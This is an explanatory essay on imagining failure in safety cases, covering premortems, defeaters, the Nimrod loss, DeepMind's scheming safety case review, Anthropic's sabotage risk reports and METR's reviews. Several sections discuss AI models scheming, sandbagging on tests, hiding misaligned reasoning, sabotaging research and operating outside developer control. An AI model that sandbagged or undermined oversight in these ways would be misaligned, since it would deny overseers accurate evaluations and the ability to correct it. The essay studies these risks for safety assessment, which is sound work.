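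The developer should be just as strict after a preparade. A convincing account of why the filter worked throughout an imagined year is not evidence that it will work, and it should not be included with the test results that support the safety case.

The effect could also narrow the search, because people give less attention to alternatives while they assume one explanation. A team that discusses a stolen account for the whole session may find it harder to think of a bad update. The preference for simple explanations adds to the problem. "He stole an account" sounds complete, but it omits that the model must also have the dangerous ability for the chatbot to be unsafe. Psychologists have tried to reduce the effect by having people explain several outcomes, either one after another or together. Asking each person in turn for one reason, as Klein does, may help in the same way.

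### Mental contrasting

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen developed mental contrasting, in which people picture a future they want and then compare it with their present situation, including what stands in the way. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tackling upcoming projects* that seeing the gap makes people feel they need to act. If they expect to succeed, they commit more strongly to the goal.

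A chatbot team could imagine a safe first year and then ask what in the company today would prevent it. Someone might answer that nobody is on call at weekends. In a premortem, the team would instead assume that a failure had happened and ask what caused it.

The research that Schollaert and colleagues cite is mostly about motivation. Oettingen's studies examined how people turn fantasies about the future into firm goals. A 2021 meta-analysis by Wang, Wang and Gai examined whether people reached their goals when they combined mental contrasting with "if this happens, I will do that" plans. Commitment to a goal and success in reaching it don't show how many hazards people noticed. Stronger commitment could even be a drawback if it makes the team more determined to release on time. The team would do better to commit to the safety claim and let the release date move.

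Schollaert and colleagues developed a team exercise, the event preview, based partly on Oettingen's method. Team members discuss five questions: what they expect, what results they want, what could help, what could get in the way, and what they plan to do. The researchers describe it as more focused on success than a premortem. They tested it on 119 teams of three, who had to solve a fictional murder by answering 20 riddles and puzzles. The 56 teams that held a preview of five to seven minutes solved an average of 9.20 puzzles, compared with 8.03 for the 63 teams that didn't (p = .037). Teams with a preview also rated their communication as slightly more open.

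The teams that did not do a preview had no discussion exercise, so any short conversation about the task might have worked just as well. Schollaert and colleagues also excluded three preview teams whose notes were missing or too brief. Teams in the other condition could not be excluded for that reason, so the exclusions may have removed some careless teams from the preview condition only. The experiment suggests that teams can do better when they think about success and obstacles together, but it had no premortem group for comparison. The preview notes also covered what could get in the way. The researchers used them to check that each team had held the discussion properly, and did not report how many obstacles the teams listed.

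## Making imagined failures change the safety argument

A premortem leaves a developer with a list of reasons for failure. The safety case is usually a separate document, and its writers are trying to show that the system is safe. They may look for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook evidence against it, a habit called confirmation bias.

Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, demonstrates the habit with a number puzzle in *421*, an episode of the engineering podcast Embedded. He shows people the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to find the rule by guessing more numbers. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the one before. People usually try 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. Some groups have carried on into the forties before somebody tried 137 to be awkward and learned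 that it fits too. A chatbot developer makes the same mistake if it tests only the requests it expects the filter to catch.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that preparing it with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss. Hawkins quotes his verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

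Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He warned engineers who draw safety arguments as diagrams not to assume the conclusion and then look for support. He also noted that official guidance clearly defined the purpose of safety cases but gave little instruction on how to write one.

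The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed success, which is different from using success framing. A team using success framing would have asked what had prevented a fire for 30 years, and whether it would continue to. Either these questions or a premortem about a fire might have led them to the danger, but a single accident can't show which would have worked better.

### Leveson's argument and the replies

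Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias because their authors start by presuming that the system is safe enough. According to Hawkins, she also complained that developers often write the safety case after finishing the system, when it is too late to influence the design, and that they treat it as a document to hand in. She proposed making certification an attempt to show that the system is unsafe.

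The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by members of a British network of safety engineers, shares her concern about bias but warns that people who look only for the negative may exchange one bias for another.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety-case rules for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster, reviewed Leveson's paper in December 2011. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why British and Australian regulators put so much effort into challenging what companies submit. He rejects her statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates, because she gave no source and North Sea figures don't support it. He also thinks she relied too heavily on the example of the Nimrod.

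Wilkinson would have liked her to say more about a 2003 study by the consultants Vectra. The study found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved hazard identification, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But Vectra reviewed the literature on perceived benefits, so the finding reflects what people thought of the rules rather than a count of hazards.

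In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, another critic, a longtime teacher of logic, argued that assessors face the same temptations whether or not the rules call the documents they review a safety case. This is a fair point about assessors, but it is less convincing about authors, who choose what goes into the documents.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but call confirmation bias a credible objection. They also found very little evidence on whether safety cases work. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

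Better evidence would be hard to collect because major accidents are rare and senior managers are unlikely to pay for two versions of the same safety work for researchers to compare. Wilkinson adds that minor injuries are no substitute, because a company's record on them doesn't indicate its risk of a major disaster.

Habli and colleagues recommend comparing rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour. For example, writing a safety case might force engineers to understand their system, or it might train them to defend it. An observer could count how often the chatbot team responded to a doubt with a new test and how often they only improved the wording of a paragraph.

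### Asking engineers why the system is unsafe

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation engineers use to present a safety argument influences the argument's structure. Hobbs later cited the experiment as some evidence that the most common notation, a tree that starts from the claim that the system is safe, leads to confirmation bias. The experiment was about the structure of arguments, so it doesn't show how many hazards the bias makes people miss.

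In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) describes six safety cases that his company, QNX, wrote between 2010 and 2016 for an operating system used in safety-critical products. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 safety case, QNX asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, record every doubt and then try to eliminate it. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. Some were trivial to fix, but others would take time, and QNX had to send the certifying body 13 formal requests, each with a plan for fixing a problem.

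One of the problems concerned an automated check that programmers had to run on their code before a colleague reviewed it. In earlier years the company had asked programmers whether they were following this rule. They said yes, and a spot check supported this. In 2018 the company asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when they hadn't followed it. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, people didn't always publish new results for the revised version. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

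The engineers also found that a bulletin warning customers about bugs sometimes went out late, and that tests in which they deliberately introduced faults did not truly represent the random errors in real use.

QNX counted real problems, but the evidence is the company's own account of its work, and there was no control group. The team was examining the product for the seventh time, so experience may explain some of the gain, and some of the problems may have been new. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the problems he gives as examples, although they had not.

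The question about the code check also asked people to remember a lapse rather than imagine one. QNX's programmers had years of practice to look back on, while the developer of a new chatbot has much less. The result therefore supports asking staff what they already know more than it supports asking them to imagine a disaster.

### Recording a doubt against a claim

QNX took its method from eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed in *Eliminative Induction* as a basis for deciding how much confidence a safety case deserves. (This is Ari Klein, not the psychologist who devised the premortem.) Engineers become more confident in a claim by eliminating reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, rather than by collecting more support. QNX's engineers look for three kinds of defeater.

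| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A tester got serious help by spreading questions over twenty conversations |
| Undermining | The evidence | The scoring program recorded a failed task whenever the connection dropped |
| Undercutting | The link between the evidence and the claim | The red team tested the version before last |

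A developer can deal with each defeater in four steps:

1. Someone attaches it to a particular claim or piece of evidence, which rules out vague answers such as "Our safeguards weren't good enough."
2. The team decides what would settle the doubt before anyone checks. People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, so a team that waits may accept a weak answer.
3. The team answers the doubt with evidence, accepts it as a remaining doubt, or withdraws the claim. To accept it, someone with the authority to do so must estimate the risk and explain it to the people who rely on the safety case.
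4. The team keeps a record of every doubt, including those it rejected and why. The SCSC working group suggests putting this in a separate side-argument, so that the main argument stays readable and reviewers don't have to ask the same questions again.

An answer to a challenge can look complete without supporting the claim being challenged. In one of the working group's examples, the claim that engineers have identified every threat to a system rests on a structured brainstorm. A challenger says that structured brainstorms are not a good approach, and the reply is that industry standards recommend them. This defends the method but doesn't show that the list of threats is complete. The challenger then names a threat that isn't on the list, and the reply is that it isn't realistic where the system operates. Even if that is true, the brainstorm may have missed other threats that are realistic.

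Assurance 2.0 is a broader method that also uses defeaters. People using it keep the usual positive argument and search for defeaters as they write it, until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, recommend vigorous and sceptical debate as the best defence against confirmation bias.

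It is hard to know when to stop looking for reasons to doubt a claim. A team that records 40 doubts and eliminates 38 has dealt with 95% of them, but this doesn't mean that its claim has a 95% chance of being true. Either of the remaining two could be enough to refute the claim, and there may be a 41st that nobody has thought of. A team that searched less thoroughly, recorded only five doubts and eliminated them all would score 100%.

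The working group suggests applying a fixed set of guidewords to every part of the argument. This at least gives the search an end, though the search can only be as thorough as the set of words. QNX looks for hazards in a similar way, using words such as "none" and "too late". For the chatbot, "too late" might make someone ask what happens if staff read an alert a day after it arrives.

### Following one premortem answer to a decision

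One answer in the chatbot's premortem was "We updated the model in June and didn't repeat the proxy tasks." The team records this as an undercutting defeater against claim A, that the model lacks the ability to give serious help. The test results may be accurate, but they describe the model at release, while the safety case covers its whole first year.

An engineer checks whether anyone could release an update without new tests and finds that they could. The doubt is justified, so the developer narrows Claim A to the tested version and adds a sub-claim that nobody can release an update until the red team has repeated the proxy tasks and the model has failed them. To support the sub-claim, the developer adds a block to its release software and has an engineer try to get an untested update past it. If the block stops the update, the developer has new evidence and has answered the defeater.

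Suppose the red team tests the update in June and the model completes several of the tasks. The developer can't make claim A for this version, so safety now depends on both the refusals and the account screening. With the earlier probabilities, and ignoring theft of the weights, the chance that the deployment is unsafe rises from 0.14 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The developer should refuse to release the update. If it could halve the chances that refusals and screening fail, to 0.05 and 0.10, the chance that the deployment is unsafe would fall to 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145, close to the original 0.14.

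A smaller doubt might remain if business customers can train their own versions of the model, because the red team can't test them all. The developer could accept this doubt if it can estimate the added risk and sets a date for reviewing the decision. If it has no idea how large the risk is, it shouldn't let customers train the model.

A safety case can be worth the effort even if it ends in a refusal. The working group considers a well-made safety case successful when it can't support its top claim, because people learn from it that the system is not yet safe.

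The team's premortem worked because there was still time to build the block. Feakins and colleagues criticise research on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release. They say aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the engines passed tests at the end. If someone in the premortem had blamed laboratory protocols in the model's training data, the developer could have acted on that much more easily before training the model than a week before release.

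### Risk cases

A risk case goes further than a list of defeaters by arguing that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

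The original purpose of risk cases is a weak reason not to use them differently now. The authorities' rejection of risk cases matters more, but how much depends on their reasons. If they were considering risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, they may not have judged whether a regulator would benefit from reading both.

The SCSC working group compares the two documents to the prosecution and defence in a trial. It accepts either one document or two, provided that the authors put proportionate effort into both sides and the decision-makers consider both.

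The safety case for a frontier system could easily get much more effort than the risk case. Twenty employees with full access might write the safety case, while two outsiders write the risk case in a month using a public version of the model. If the outsiders find little, a regulator might feel reassured even though they found little because they couldn't see much. If they find a serious flaw in the safety argument, the developer should have to repair it before release, but the regulator still won't know how large the risk is.

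### Defeaters in Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe how six reviewers examined the case with Assurance 2.0, each working about one day a week for three months. As Leveson had recommended, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

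DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as good as the most skilled humans at evading oversight and had at least a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both abilities.

The reviewers challenged the first step with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released bad software and lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary controls let a harmful change through without anyone having to evade oversight. Both accidents contradict DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

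CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. The reviewers counted financial losses as severe only above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that, while CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Because both incidents were accidents, they show that one bad change can do enormous damage, but not how easily a scheming model could get such a change approved.

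The second step depended on test results. The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

To judge how strong this evidence was, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without the ability has a 0.95 chance of failing the tests, and a model that has the ability but may hide it has a 0.6 chance. The ratio is about 1.6, so someone who began with even odds that the model lacked the ability should raise their estimate from 50% to only about 61% after seeing it fail. Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers like these because they found such estimates too subjective. They said that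 the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs weren't directly useful.

Other doubts concerned what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It had listed some defeaters and said that the argument would still hold in the near future, but it had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

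Barrett and colleagues judged the document by the standards they thought right for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. They praised DeepMind for presenting its argument and some of its weaknesses more openly than most developers do. Unlike METR, an outside evaluator that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, they had little contact with the company they were reviewing, so DeepMind couldn't answer each defeater and have the reviewers respond.

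The review shows that people who look for failure can find serious gaps in a real AI safety case. It is weaker evidence for any particular method of looking. The reviewers noticed many of the concerns when they first read the document on their own, and those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. All six reviewers were trying to show that the system was unsafe, so no comparison group used success framing.

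At the end of the project, the reviewers reread their first notes and found several significant points that nobody had developed. One was that a model doesn't need to be good at evading oversight if the oversight doesn't work. Even a team looking for defeaters had failed to follow up on some, which is a good reason to start the record on the first day.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people worse at judging what is true. He would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.

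Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think that Greenblatt has described "paper safety", in which a developer writes a document merely to confirm a decision, and that safety engineers have long criticised this too. But their reply describes good practice, and Greenblatt can point to the Nimrod as an example of what happens without it. AI developers have far less experience with safety cases than the defence industry had.

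Collecting evidence without an argument makes gaps easy to miss. Someone could have a folder of good test results and not notice that the results were for an old version of the model, or that nobody had considered theft of the weights. They have to work out what the results are supposed to show before they can notice what is missing.

Hobbs's method could address part of Greenblatt's concern. Hobbs settles the argument before looking for evidence, and asks everyone with a stake in it whether the evidence would convince them if it existed. The chatbot's developer could agree with a regulator in advance to withdraw claim A if the model completes more than two of the ten proxy tasks. If the model then completes three, the developer can't decide afterwards that three is close enough.

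## What AI developers and regulators do now

In October 2025 Anthropic published a 60-page assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage people's work and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Sam Bowman, who wrote *The Checklist*, was a coauthor. The team had planned to argue on three separate grounds that the models were safe, but found that they couldn't, so they listed nine routes to disaster and examined each one. Their approach shifted from something close to success framing to something close to failure framing.

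### The three arguments Anthropic abandoned

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said the team originally planned to argue that Claude Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of doing so, and that Anthropic would notice and intervene if it tried. Any one of these would have been enough for safety, so each would be its own success set in a success tree.

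The capability argument proved dubious for simple forms of sabotage. Bowman said current models can "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody is monitoring them or trying to stop them.

The argument about intentions almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign aims, but he couldn't rule out that something in a particular conversation might make a model act out of character and that the model would then have a chance to do damage.

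Bowman thought researchers knew what a good argument about noticing and intervening would require, but that no leading developer had all the infrastructure for one. Monitoring still involved awkward trade-offs with privacy and response time.

Three arguments are attractive because, if they are independent, they are unlikely to all be wrong. If each has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.001. But a single hidden fact could defeat all three. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that the model can conceal its abilities and aims well enough to mislead both the testers and the monitors. The chance that all three arguments are wrong is then at least 0.05, which is fifty times higher.

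Bowman's team dropped the plan because it couldn't support the arguments. He didn't say that the plan had caused anyone to overlook a hazard, so the change of approach isn't evidence that people find fewer hazards when they imagine success.

### Nine pathways to catastrophe

A harm pathway describes how an AI system's action or misuse could lead to a severe outcome. Each of the team's pathways describes the critical action by the model that would prepare the way for a catastrophe, and most end before the catastrophe itself. The table groups the nine pathways in the pilot report with the eight in Anthropic's August 2026 report.

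| Category | Pathways in 2025 | Pathways in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining research on safety | 2 | 2 |
| Tampering that helps future misaligned models | 2 | 2 |
| Leaks that damage the developer | 1 | 0 |
| Operating outside the developer's control | 2 | 2 |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | 1 | 1 |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | 1 | 1 |

Once it had the list, the team gathered the relevant evidence and wrote a few dozen small claims, for example that a certain kind of monitoring should catch a certain kind of behaviour. It then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway, explaining how the claims together showed that the risk was low.

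METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three general claims for safety that Anthropic still used throughout its report: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found these claims reassuring but not sufficient, so they also analysed each pathway to harm separately. The pilot therefore used imagined failures to decide what to examine and positive arguments to explain why each danger was small.

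The team concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It called the document a risk report because the document described the level of risk, whereas "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had met a risk level set in advance. Bowman gave the further reason that other industries expect safety cases to rest on decades of experience and failure statistics that AI developers don't have.

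### What the pilot cost and what it turned up

The work took about six months. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and the report on it at the end of October, so the report mainly described a model that was no longer the company's newest. The authors accepted the delay so that the assessment would be complete.

The team spent most of the last several months gathering information. They supposed that the model had done something strange, then found out who would see it, whom those people would tell, whether anyone would get paged and what would happen automatically. Bowman said this required talking to hundreds of people. The team also kept revising its list of pathways until it felt reasonably confident that ruling those out would rule out sabotage more generally.

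The questions are much like those that would have revealed that the chatbot's alert was going to someone who had left. This was not a premortem, though, since nobody seems to have announced a disaster and asked staff to write down the causes. Following an imagined event through the company one person at a time can show that a safeguard is written down but not in place.

Bowman and Wagner's team discovered that nobody had been tracking a problem with file permissions, even though the arguments about two or three of the pathways depended on those permissions. It also found that a neglected method for studying a model's internal workings could make part of the argument much stronger. The team reported substantial revisions to its threat models, and changes to how Anthropic trained models so that their written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor. By the measures used for premortems,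 the exercise found at least one real weakness and changed what the company did.

It is difficult to say how much the nine pathways contributed, because the pilot changed both the framing of the safety case and its subject. Anthropic had been working on safety cases about misalignment for more than two years and had prepared detailed ones for hypothetical future models. Bowman said that having to deal with a real model, and with the company's actual security, changed the team's focus dramatically. The team might have found the permissions problem just as quickly if it had kept its original plan and asked what had to be true for monitoring to work, but nobody tried that approach with the real model.

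### The 2026 reports

Anthropic promised similar reports for all future models that advanced the frontier. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) again covered sabotage, and organised much of the evidence under claims about what earlier models and alignment tests had shown. The 186-page August report covers three broad threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published it about a month after the date it applies to, 15 July, which was a much shorter delay than for the pilot.

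The pathway on leaks had been removed by August. There may be a good reason, such as that the other pathways cover the serious cases. Removing an entry from a hazard list needs as much justification as adding one, and that justification could sensibly go in the record of rejected doubts that the SCSC working group recommends.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Several later claims depend on this one because they are based on inferring, from the absence of observed misalignment, that there is little of it. That inference is reasonable only if the models couldn't have hidden their misalignment. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that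 covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

Claim 7 deals with hazards that aren't on the list. Anthropic divides the total risk from misalignment into parts:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately

Anthropic claims that the middle term is low because its threat modelling was sufficient. Developers rarely state this claim outright, and it is useful that Anthropic does. Hawkins's insulin pump engineers needed the same claim for their three-item hazard log and would have found it false. But Anthropic's support for the claim is essentially that its staff thought carefully and that the eight pathways cover what they could think of. Careful thought by the people who made a list is weak evidence that the list is complete. The claim also gets only about two pages, compared with about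 nine for the claim on covert capabilities, though page count is a crude measure.

In August Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". None of the eight pathways was new, so the higher rating reflects greater concern about hazards the company had already listed. The rating also covered a model Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release, because the pathways include harm inside the company.

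### Missing hazards and weak evidence

An outside reviewer can criticise a risk report for omitting a hazard or for failing to show that a listed hazard is under control. Only an omission is direct evidence of whether the developer's framing led it to look in the right places, because weak tests can undermine a report even when its list of hazards is complete.

In its October 2025 review of the pilot, METR agreed with Anthropic's reasoning that low risk across the nine pathways would mean low sabotage risk overall. Its criticisms concerned the evidence, mainly that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests in the report would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely and still rated the risk as low. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic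 had since addressed some of them.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR objected that the argument omitted the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate AI research before it could automate all of it. Such an acceleration could also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance if models improved faster than anyone could test them.

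The same review also found problems with the evidence. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff's use of Opus 4.6, and METR thought the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

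These were different faults. A larger and better survey might have settled whether Opus 4.6 could replace researchers, but it wouldn't have revealed the danger of partial automation unless someone had also asked about it.

The omission suggests that imagining failure is not always enough to find a hazard. Anthropic started from a bad outcome but defined it as full automation, and a team explaining why full automation hasn't happened has no particular reason to consider a laboratory where people still make the decisions but everything moves twice as fast. A premortem could have found the hazard if its leader had announced a different disaster, and a backcast might have found it if the team had asked what has to stay true for safety testing to keep up. Nobody tried either, so we can't tell which would have been more likely to work, but the case does show how much depends on the wording of the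 imagined outcome.

Partial automation soon became a practical concern. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. By its August report, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research and was comparing its progress with a doubling of the earlier rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both organizations had already identified the hazard, so their dispute was over how to measure it.

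For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the other main part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism of the evidence, since a low rating that depends on limited abilities will stop being valid as models improve, but it does not show that the list of eight pathways is incomplete.

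One incident is harder to classify. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, and changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anthropic had already listed these weapons as a risk, but it hadn't noticed the gap, which could itself lead to harm. A developer can list every broad route to disaster and still miss the specific fault that would make one of them possible. Premortem answers tend to be about such faults, while risk reports are mostly organised by route.

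### How much reviewers can see

The October 2026 review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during the process.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees, and that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. An evaluator who can read internal messages and question staff may learn about a shortened testing schedule or an unmonitored filter without having to guess.

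Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment of research acceleration, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but other scientists can't check how well the redacted evidence supports them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to concentrate on verifying developers' claims. She considers the claims too vague to confirm or refute, and says no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Cotra is writing about work she and her colleagues do at METR, but in a personal capacity.

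Her proposal resembles Greenblatt's preference for evidence over safety cases, but it is particularly useful for finding hazards. An investigator who begins with a separate question can look for hazards the developer didn't list, while someone who checks the developer's claims one by one will spend most of their time on that list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes this approach, examining one hazard, a model operating without permission inside a company, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The drawback, as with Greenblatt's preference, is that nobody has to explain how the findings together show that the risk is acceptable.

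### How other developers identify risks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that explains which dangers they look for and what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. These frameworks apply to many models, so they contain less detail about any one system than a risk report does, but they show which dangers each company looks for first.

Meta's framework of February 2025 is the most explicit use of failure framing. The company starts with catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then works with outside experts to map the causal routes that could lead to each. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets its critical capability levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. When a model reaches one of these levels, DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model. It therefore uses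 failure framing to set the thresholds but requires a positive argument to justify release.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list of tracked dangers manageable, but requiring that a danger be measurable could exclude a real one because nobody has found a way to test for it. OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for dangers that don't yet meet all five criteria, and it might be a good place for an evaluator to start looking for omissions.

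*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered four areas, including risk identification. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would still have scored only 52%.

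Companies generally didn't search systematically for unknown risks, which was one of the most common gaps. The frameworks start with much the same dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and focus mostly on measuring how close a model has come to them. A company can therefore study those dangers very thoroughly without ever looking for others. SaferAI, which did the scoring, recommends open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without being told what harm to look for.

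The scores assess only what companies wrote down, and a company might search for hazards more or less widely than its framework promises. Months of asking staff questions uncovered Anthropic's file-permissions problem, which a reader could not have predicted from any policy. The scoring also didn't count the hazards each company found, so a high or low score for a framework that starts from catastrophic outcomes wouldn't show whether starting there works.

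The companies prefer failure framing for deciding what to worry about. But most of them imagine harm as something that could happen, and do not ask staff to suppose it has already happened and explain why. Premortems do ask this, so the experiments on them support these frameworks only indirectly.

### What the rules require

Regulators have generally told developers what to document but let them choose how to search. The table shows what three sets of rules or guidance require or recommend.

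| Text | Legal force | Argument that the system is safe | Account of how it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding duties | Yes, why the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, scenarios for each identified risk |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | No | In part, through summaries of risk assessments |
| UK AISI's safety case templates | None | Yes | Yes, as the basis for tests |

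The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means.

The Code's safety chapter sets out the search in stages:

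1. The developer considers four risks in every case. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It compiles a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must take account of incidents and near misses, and of what it knows about similar models.
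3. It examines the nature and sources of the risks on that list and decides which are systemic.
4. It writes scenarios showing how each identified risk could come about, in suitable number and detail.
5. It uses the scenarios to model and estimate the risks, along with test results and other evidence.
6. It decides whether the risks are acceptable and explains why in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which the explanation would no longer hold.

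Developers who follow the Code thus write both kinds of document. The scenarios describe failures, and the explanation in the last stage is close to a safety case and includes some of its own defeaters. The chatbot's developer, for example, might write that the argument fails if the model completes the proxy tasks after an update. With its second stage, the Code comes closer than the other texts to requiring a search for unlisted hazards.

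The Code doesn't tell developers how to think of scenarios. A team could run a premortem, work backward from a safe year, or copy last year's list. If the chatbot's team writes three scenarios but leaves out the novice who wants help with a failed attempt, it has apparently still completed stage four. To catch the omission, an official would have to notice the missing scenario or ask how the team had searched. The phrase "suitable number and detail" gives the official grounds to ask, but it doesn't set a number that the official could insist on.

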